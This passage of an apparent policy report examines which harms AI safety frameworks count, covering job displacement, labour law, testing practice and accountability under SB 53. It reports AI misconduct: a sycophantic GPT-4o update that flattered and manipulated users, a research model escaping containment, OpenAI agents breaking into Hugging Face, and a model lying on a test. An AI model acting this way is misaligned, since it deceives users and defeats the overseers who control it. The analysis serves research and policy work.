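If the assessor uses the gross figure, the harm is plausible, since it is easy to describe how a capable model could lead to layoffs. The harm is probably also net new, because no tool available in 2021 could have replaced support workers as cheaply or on such a scale.

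The measurability test is harder for labour displacement to meet. A developer can evaluate how well a model does a support worker's tasks, and OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with professionals on realistic work. But these evaluations can't show how many employers will adopt the model or what they will do with the time it saves. If support becomes cheaper, companies might offer more of it and keep their staff. Evaluations of hacking ability have a similar gap, because they don't show how many people will attack. The gap is wider for jobs because a productive tool can increase employment in an occupation as well as reduce it.

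The fifth criterion, that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible remedy exists, is probably the biggest obstacle to counting displacement. A worker feels the loss as soon as her pay stops, but three million layoffs would build up over months or years. Governments could also tax the gains and support those who lost out. Davis and von Wachter report that such support is modest in practice, and that even Germany's generous unemployment insurance replaces only a small part of the long-term loss. But under the criterion, a remedy only has to be feasible, even if no one provides it. OpenAI could therefore accept that displacement would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave it out.

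### Deaths after job loss

Losing a job can shorten a person's life, though most of these regimes treat lost income and physical injury as separate kinds of harm. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) studied men in Pennsylvania who lost stable jobs in the early and mid-1980s. It matched a 5% sample of the state's employment records to federal death records up to 2006.

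All the men in Sullivan and von Wachter's main sample had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, at a firm with at least 50 employees. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce had fallen at least 30% below its peak. From 1987 to 1993, about 5.2 in 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 in 1,000 of the others. After adjusting for age, past earnings and other differences, Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that displaced men's death rates were 50–100% higher in the year after the layoff. The estimated increase then shrank, but was still 10–15% after 20 years.

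Because firms may dismiss their least healthy workers first, the study also compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including the men who kept their jobs, with workers at stable firms. A firm's choice of whom to dismiss can't distort that comparison, and the results were similar. Lower pay seems to explain much of the long-term effect, since men who lost more earnings also had larger increases in mortality.

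The same arithmetic can be applied to the layoffs case. The yearly death rate in the sample was about 0.4% in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which would mean 120 deaths a year among 30,000 workers. An increase of an eighth, the middle of the long-term range, adds 15:

30,000 × 0.004 × 0.125 = 15 extra deaths a year

In the first year, an increase of 50–100% would add 60 to 120 deaths. That is more than California's threshold of 50 and at least as many as in the suicides case.

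These figures are only a rough guide. The study covered men with long tenure in a state with a very severe recession, and Sullivan and von Wachter say it may overstate the average effect. The data also didn't show who lost employer health insurance, which many Americans have. The effect was small for men displaced near retirement. Younger or female support workers would have a lower death rate to begin with.

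Results from Europe are mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study that found extra deaths among men for up to four years after job loss, and a Finnish one that found none. A Dutch study of older men, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015), found that losing a job when a firm suddenly closed raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points. That would be 180 extra deaths among 30,000 such men.

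None of these studies measures the effect on everyone else. The blog Healthcare Economist points out that other firms may hire more people after a mass layoff, and that the new hires' health may improve. Average death rates in the US have tended to fall during recessions. This is compatible with the Pennsylvania results, because the people who lose long-held jobs are a small part of the population.

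Under product law, the extra deaths would be the right kind of harm, but nobody could identify which deaths the layoffs caused. If 135 workers die in a year when 120 deaths were expected, the chance that the layoffs caused any particular death is about 11%. A family that had to show the layoffs were more likely than not the cause would lose. Environmental law would also exclude these deaths, as it would the deaths from hospital closures that the Supreme Court imagined in *Metropolitan Edison*.

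### Why economists and courts usually leave it out

Pollution is an externality that destroys something of value, such as clean water. A new bakery that takes customers from an old one hurts the old baker only through the market, and the customers gain from lower prices. Economists call effects like the bakery's pecuniary externalities, which are gains or losses that people cause others through prices and wages.

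In the standard theory of competitive markets, pecuniary externalities don't reduce economic efficiency, because one person's loss is another's gain. Suppose a model that costs $10,000 a year replaces a support worker who earns $45,000, and she finds another job at $36,000. She loses $9,000 a year and her old employer saves $35,000, a net gain of $26,000. If wages reflect the value of what people produce, society still gets the support work and also gets what she produces in her new job. Counting only her loss would make the change look harmful even though it made society richer.

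Layoffs are a normal part of a growing economy. Davis and von Wachter estimate that US employers made about 9 million layoffs a quarter in 2011, many of which caused little hardship. Moving people and capital to more productive firms raises living standards, so a rule that treated every lost job as damage would count much of economic growth as harm.

Courts reached a similar position long before economists had a term for it. In an English case of 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. They lost the case because the rival had done nothing unlawful. Courts still generally hold that fair competition isn't a tort, so people who lose money to it, as the schoolmasters did, can't sue for the loss, however large.

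One reply is that the gains and losses go to different people. Economists often call a change efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. In the example, the employer could pay the support worker $9,000 a year and keep $26,000, but it is not required to.

The second reply is that the standard theory assumes complete markets, in which people can insure themselves against any risk. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when markets are incomplete or people lack information, pecuniary externalities can make the whole economy less efficient. A support worker can't buy private insurance against her occupation becoming obsolete, so the Supreme Court's argument in *East River*, that a business can insure itself against a broken turbine, doesn't apply to her.

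Standard economic models may also understate how much workers lose. Davis and von Wachter tested several leading models of unemployment against their data, and even the closest predicted less than a quarter of the actual loss in earnings. In these models, people who lose a job soon find another that is nearly as good, so an assessor who relied on them would have little reason to count job loss as a harm.

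### Evidence from 2026

The evidence on whether AI is already displacing workers is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, updated August 2026) uses US payroll records that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do and compares how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

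The study found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

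The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, with little change in how many people left their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it more as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their data than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, argued that AI was not the most plausible explanation. In the updated paper, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which partly answers critics who blame higher rates. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and UK.

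France shows a similar pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment was not clearly different at firms that used AI intensively.

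The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that it is too early to determine the overall effect. It says the first redundancies attributable to AI have mostly been in finance and IT. French firms expect a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, according to a survey of about 7,000 firms by Genre and Parpais.

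Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The clearest signs of displacement so far are jobs that employers never offered. Unlike a support worker who is laid off, a 23-year-old who would have been hired without AI has no previous salary or layoff date, and she probably doesn't know that she lost anything. The estimate of 1.4 years' pay doesn't apply to her, because it comes from people who already had stable jobs.

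### Rules that make employers count lost jobs

Labour law counts job losses, but it places the duties on employers. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 generally applies to employers with at least 100 full-time workers. They must give 60 days' notice before closing a site or unit where 50 or more people will lose their jobs. They must also give notice before a mass layoff of at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if they are a third or more of its workforce. The notice goes to the workers or their union, as well as to the state and local government. An employer that fails to give notice can owe up to 60 days' back pay.

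The WARN Act therefore has a severity threshold and a rule for adding losses together. An employer's smaller layoffs at the same site within 90 days count together unless the employer shows that they had separate causes, but layoffs by different employers don't count together. In the layoffs case, 200 employers dismiss an average of 150 people each. An employer that dismissed 150 of the 1,000 people at a site but kept a smaller support team wouldn't normally have to give notice.

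New York's stricter law covers employers with 50 or more full-time workers in the state and requires 90 days' notice. Since March 2025, the state's form has also included a question about whether automation contributed to the layoffs and, if so, what kind. No employer said yes in the first few months. An employer can often describe layoffs involving automation as restructuring, and answering the question doesn't require it to study or reduce the effects on workers.

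Under an EU directive of 1998, an employer planning collective redundancies must consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid them, reduce their number and soften their consequences. The employer must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days later.

German works councils, which employees elect, have stronger rights. An employer must tell the council about plans to use AI, and the council can bring in an expert to assess it. If the change would seriously disadvantage staff at a company with more than 20 employees, the two sides normally negotiate a "social plan" to compensate for the economic losses, often through severance pay. If they can't agree, a conciliation board can impose one, except at some newer companies and for some smaller staff cuts. Of these rules, this is the closest to a risk assessment that counts displacement,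 because the negotiators have to consider how much the workers will lose.

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act does much less for people who lose their jobs. It only requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them at work. For systems used in employment decisions, this duty now starts in December 2027. It covers software that assigns shifts or evaluates staff, but a chatbot that answers customers isn't normally high-risk, and the workers it replaces aren't subject to its decisions.

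In the US, senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained, and how many positions they had decided not to fill. That last figure would cover some of the reduced hiring that notice laws miss, though it would still depend on employers' own explanations of their decisions.

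| Rule | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| WARN Act | Larger US employers | Give 60 days' notice |
| New York's notice law | Employers with 50 or more full-time workers in the state | Give 90 days' notice and answer the question about automation |
| EU redundancy directive | Employers planning collective redundancies | Consult workers' representatives and notify an authority |
| German works council law | Employers with a works council | Inform the council and usually negotiate compensation |
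| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Employers using high-risk AI on staff | Inform workers before use |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (proposed) | Large companies and federal agencies | Report job effects every quarter |

These rules give a developer duties only as an employer of its own staff, not when its customers cut jobs. Each employer reports or negotiates over its own layoffs, so none of the 200 employers has to consider the total of 30,000 layoffs.

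### What developers measure voluntarily

Developers are better placed to see that total, and some already study how their models affect work. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with the company's Claude models to a standard list of occupational tasks and records whether people hand a task over to the model or use it to help them do the task. Early data covered only Anthropic's consumer products, but later releases include use by businesses that build Claude into their own software.

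OpenAI researchers helped develop another widely used measure, which rates how far language models could speed up the tasks in each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by these ratings, then used Anthropic's data to find that the decline was concentrated where people hand tasks over to AI. Without Anthropic's records, they would have had much less evidence about how people were using AI in each occupation.

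Neither measure counts lost jobs. The ratings estimate what a model could do, and the index records what people ask Claude to do. A rise in automated support tasks could therefore mean layoffs, more customers served or a switch from a rival's model. To find out which, Anthropic would need employment records from the businesses that use Claude.

The research is also voluntary, so Anthropic can change the index or stop publishing it. No result would trigger a safeguard under its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the index showed that 200 employers had handed nearly all their support work to Claude within a year, the company could still release its next model as planned.

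## What the boundary does to testing and mitigation

Judging by what they publish, AI developers test most thoroughly for the harms their frameworks count, and use their strongest safeguards against them. The frameworks may not be the reason. A company that includes pathogens in its framework because it worries about them might have tested for them without a framework.

### What developers publish about other harms

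*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers seven subjects that most frontier safety frameworks leave out: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders. They scored the detail on each subject from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough to understand the result in context).

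Developers' own reports scored an average of 0.77, and outside evaluations scored an average of 2.64. The method probably exaggerates this gap. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for each subject, so they would rarely find an evaluation that had nothing to report on it, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every subject it skipped.

The differences among the developers' own reports are more informative. Sensitive content got the most consistent coverage, while only 8.06% of reports covered data and moderation labour. Reporting on bias declined over time but rose in the last quarter studied. Reporting on environmental impact dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2023, shortly before OpenAI published its first framework that December.

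Ten interviews with people at model developers suggest that companies pushed older concerns aside for reasons other than the new frameworks. One interviewee said companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Another said their company downplays bias in the current political climate. The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Most frameworks don't count sensitive content, but developers test for it heavily because business customers worry about their reputations.

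Reuel and colleagues measured only what developers report, and companies may run tests they never publish. The study also excluded joint evaluations with outside testers on subjects such as biosecurity, so we can't tell from its scores how reporting on counted harms would have rated on the same scale.

### Counted harms usually get deeper tests

*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a separate review of company practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes tests for counted harms. Its July edition describes one developer's cybersecurity tests, which included 58 hacking challenges in five categories, three simulated networks and 39 more challenges from a public benchmark. The November edition lists biology tests with human and expert baselines, some of them run by an outside organisation. Few of the reports that Reuel and colleagues scored were nearly this detailed.

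There are exceptions. Meta's framework counts cyberattacks, but the July entry for cyberattack tests on one of Meta's Llama models lists "minimal details" and no quantitative results.

Developers also publish few safety results for AI agents, whatever the harm. The latest AI Agent Index, which covers public information up to the end of 2025, found no published internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents and no published third-party test data for 23. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents had their own system cards, which describe a system's tests and safeguards. Test results for an uncounted harm may therefore be missing because developers publish little about safety in general.

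### Benchmarks and research papers

Public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, often omit harms that developers must count. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice. They checked the model's labels against those that human experts gave to a sample of 597 questions. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark tested whether models make things up, and 31.2% tested whether they perform reliably. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI autonomously, even though loss of control is one of the four risks that the code requires developers to assess.

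We can learn little from this result about developers' own safety tests. The six benchmarks are mostly general exams of knowledge and reasoning, and developers check for dangerous capabilities with more specialised tests, many of them private. But the result shows that naming a risk in a code doesn't by itself produce public tests for it.

A newer project shows some influence in the other direction. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into four groups, and its researchers say they based the groups on the EU's code. The code's list therefore determined what the dashboard displays, although the benchmarks already existed.

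Universities don't have frontier safety frameworks, so their research papers are a useful comparison. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes problems in deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these problems, but the universities' share was also low, at 6%.

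If the frameworks were the main reason for the companies' neglect, the universities should have done much better. But universities may face a different obstacle, since outside researchers rarely get data on how people use deployed models. The study also left out system cards, so it covers research, not the tests that companies run before a release.

### A counted risk holds up Astra

Astra is the clearest case of a counted risk delaying a model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

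On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded it couldn't rule out this level of ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

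Further tests led to the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

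OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI also paused some training on its latest models for two weeks that summer, but the threshold probably wasn't the main reason. In August it cited both the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra. In September it said it had paused in response to the break-in, to harden its training systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) also linked the pause to the break-in.

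Some measures trace directly to the threshold. After the break-in, OpenAI required new monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated its stronger models with tools. OpenAI says it extended this requirement to all use of Astra with tools once it determined, on 7 August, that Astra might be Critical. The date and the stated reason both suggest that the framework prompted the extension.

OpenAI paused training again in September, also after an incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this pause to a research model that found a gap in the network filtering and escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

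Developers can also decide not to enforce a threshold. OpenAI's leadership has the final say, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing or limiting some releases but neither was stopping.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI has handled harms outside the framework differently. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

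OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed testing before release. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The model did well on the standard tests and in a small user trial, but the trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it was unlikely to expose the sycophancy.

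The OpenAI tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it did not test for sycophancy before release, even though its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it.

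By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem from early use and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measurement or testers' impressions. That standard requires less evidence than the Preparedness Framework's measurability criterion does.

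### Mental health joins the routine tests

Six months after the withdrawal, OpenAI expanded its standard tests for new models to cover emotional reliance, such as attachment to a chatbot at the expense of real relationships, and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania. The standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm. None of these tests is part of the framework.

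OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150,000 per 100 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that, between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health. OpenAI created both sets of questions for the October launch and used the same definitions of good and bad answers to train the model and to score it. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to the tests.

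In a more independent check, clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired answers from the newer model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common in recent real conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short. The October tests included difficult long conversations, in which OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable. Tests of long conversations are the most relevant to the suicides case. OpenAI later reported further gains for GPT-5.5 Instant, including a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases.

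It is hard to say what prompted the new tests. OpenAI's promise to improve its evaluations after the GPT-4o episode could have been enough, but so could the lawsuit the Raine family filed against it in August 2025.

### Releases held back without a threshold

OpenAI has also held back models that had not reached a framework threshold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that staff had been using internally. The model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

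*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

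These decisions show that a company can stop a model even when no threshold requires it to. But they are weak counterexamples to the boundary as a whole, because a model that oversteps its instructions is close to loss of control, which OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework covers. Neither decision was about discrimination, users' mental health or jobs. The GPT-4o withdrawal is a better counterexample, but it came after the model's release.

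### Other ways to reduce an uncounted harm

| Route | When it usually works | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework threshold | During development or before release | Yes, unless leadership overrules it |
| Review of everyday behaviour | Before release | Yes, if the company treats bad results as blocking |
| Business customers | Before release, through what they ask for | Only indirectly, by not buying |
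| Usage policy | After release, when someone breaks it | No |
| Complaints and press coverage | Days or weeks after release | No, but they can lead to a withdrawal |
| Lawsuits | Months or years after an injury | Rarely |

A usage policy restricts what people do with a model, so it works best against deliberate misuse. It wouldn't have helped with the GPT-4o update, because the users who got flattering answers hadn't broken any rule. OpenAI now relies partly on usage policies to manage the risk of persuasion.

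Complaints can work quickly when users notice the problem, as they do when millions of people talk to a sycophantic chatbot. But an older applicant in the hiring case sees only her own rejection, so she has no grounds to complain until someone compares thousands of results.

Lawsuits are slower. Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, for example, took more than a year to settle. But a developer that expects to be sued may test more carefully before its next release, so a lawsuit can affect many people outside the case.

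Customers have influence early on, but they use it for their own concerns. An employer that could be sued for age discrimination has good reason to ask how a model treats older applicants. The 200 employers in the layoffs case have no such reason to ask about lost jobs, because cutting staff costs is part of what they are paying for.

### What would show that the boundary made the difference

One good test of the boundary's effect would be to follow a harm that crosses it. OpenAI added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, while Google's framework covered it before and after. A researcher could use the 0–3 scale from Reuel and colleagues to score the detail of both companies' published manipulation tests in the year before and the year after that date.

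Suppose OpenAI's average rose from 1 to 2.5 and Google's rose from 2 to 2.5. Google's increase of 0.5 would be a rough estimate of how much OpenAI's average would have risen anyway, for example because better tests had become available. Subtracting it from OpenAI's increase of 1.5 leaves 1.0 as the estimated effect of counting the harm. With only two companies and a few models each, other explanations would remain possible. The EU's code also requires signatories to assess manipulation, so the code might have caused more of the increase than the company's document did.

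Comparing companies whose frameworks list different harms is easier but less convincing. Cohere's framework covers discrimination, and its reports averaged 1.83 for bias in the study by Reuel and colleagues, ahead of OpenAI at 1.47 and Anthropic at 1.22. But Google scored 2.0, though its framework doesn't cover discrimination. Cohere also sells mainly to businesses, which may have wanted information about bias whatever the framework covered.

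Evidence of a harm can also lead a company to list it. NVIDIA, which does count discrimination, drew up its list of hazards partly from incident reports and consultation, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A company that already has evidence of a harm may be more likely both to list it and to test for it.

Shared expert opinion could have the same effect across the field. The UK's AI Security Institute isn't bound by any company's framework, yet the main capabilities covered in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* are chemistry and biology, cyber, and autonomy, much the same as on the companies' lists. Governments and companies may have reached the same view of which dangers are worst, or they may have copied each other.

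Internal records would tell us more than any comparison of published documents. Budgets, staff time and dated decisions could show whether a team ran a test because the framework required it, and whether anyone proposed a test for an uncounted harm and was turned down. OpenAI has said that at the time of the GPT-4o update, it was researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet made that work part of its release process. It hasn't said whether the work would have moved faster if the framework had counted the harm.

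## Who answers for harms left out

A developer can be sued over a harm that falls below the reporting threshold in a frontier AI law. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in under older, more general laws.

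### Explaining, being judged, paying and changing course

Sociologists often describe accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a developer, and a forum, such as a regulator, that can judge the actor, demand changes or enforce sanctions. *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, starts from this description. In practice, people use "accountability" for four obligations, and Bonta is pursuing all of them.

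California Attorney General Bonta first sought an explanation from OpenAI through a subpoena, which his office served on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI replied with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

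A court may also judge OpenAI's conduct, and it would need a standard to do so. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The objection has some merit, since Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the evaluator METR told Congress many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But following common practice isn't always a defence. In a 1932 negligence case, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either.

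Bonta also wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, and he wants a judge to order it to change how it operates. Penalties go to public funds, so a company can pay them without compensating any victim.

An organization can meet one of these obligations and avoid the others. Character Technologies settled with Megan Garcia before any jury judged its product's design. The Canadian benefits department published its reasons for expecting little harm, but nobody was responsible for rejecting weak reasons.

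### What SB 53 penalises

Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the money. There are four kinds of violation:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
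- failing to comply with its own framework

SB 53 does not penalize developers for causing harm. If a model helps someone kill 200 people, its developer owes nothing under the law as long as it published a compliant framework, followed it, reported the incident on time and told the truth. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the legislature traded away liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The draft federal SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

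*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. This leaves a gap, because public bodies have no claim to check when a company says nothing about a harm.

### Does a narrower framework mean less exposure?

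The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times, based on promises that OpenAI wrote itself. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

The first dispute, which Fortune reported in February 2026, was over whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed this model lacked that ability.

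The second dispute is about the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had said it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, but then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident it complied. The Midas Project's complaint would have been much weaker if the framework had never mentioned tiers.

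Precise promises are the easiest to enforce. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A company that expected a $1 million penalty for such a release might follow its rule next time, or it might write a vaguer rule that is harder to enforce.

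OpenAI still keeps its older Preparedness Framework but names a newer document as its framework under SB 53. Breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework may therefore no longer count as breaking the framework that SB 53 enforces.

Several things limit the incentive to write a narrow framework. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a developer can't escape that requirement by omitting weapons. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation for a company just above the $500 million cutoff, so a narrow framework doesn't save much money.

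These limits do little for harms that the Act doesn't count as catastrophic. But a developer that adds hiring discrimination to its framework might take on less legal risk than its lawyers fear. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a promise about hiring arguably isn't part of the framework, even if it appears in the same document. No court has ruled on this, and breaking the promise could still be deceptive under consumer protection law.

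The most important limit is that SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact. Bonta's suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which have no $1 billion threshold. The complaint uses OpenAI's own warnings, going back nearly a decade, to argue that the attack was foreseeable, so writing a risk down can help a plaintiff later. But leaving it out offers only partial protection, because courts often ask what a reasonable company should have foreseen, and a company that avoided looking for risks may also do badly on that test.

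### Many hands in the hiring case

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing, so no single person's mistake explained the deaths.

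In the hiring case, three companies contributed to the rejection of each of the 40,000 older applicants, and their defenses may all be true. The model developer can say that it sold a general-purpose model and never saw the applications. The firm that built the screening tool can say that it couldn't retrain the model and that employers chose the selection criteria. The employer can say that it relied on the firm's assurances and couldn't inspect the model.

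Thompson proposed judging people by what they contributed, and excusing them only if they were compelled to act or were ignorant through no fault of their own. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have controlled very little, and blaming the whole organisation, because that lets each member escape blame. By his standard, the developer's ignorance of the age bias is a poor excuse if a simple test would have revealed it. The employer has a better excuse if it asked for test results and received misleading ones.

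One party's blame doesn't reduce another's, so the developer can be fully responsible for failing to test even if the employer also failed to check. Compensation does have to be divided, because an applicant who lost $10,000 should receive $10,000 only once. Nissenbaum also wanted to keep accountability separate from liability to compensate, because otherwise everyone else can feel excused once one party has paid. The UN Guiding Principles similarly give each company duties that fit its own connection to the harm.

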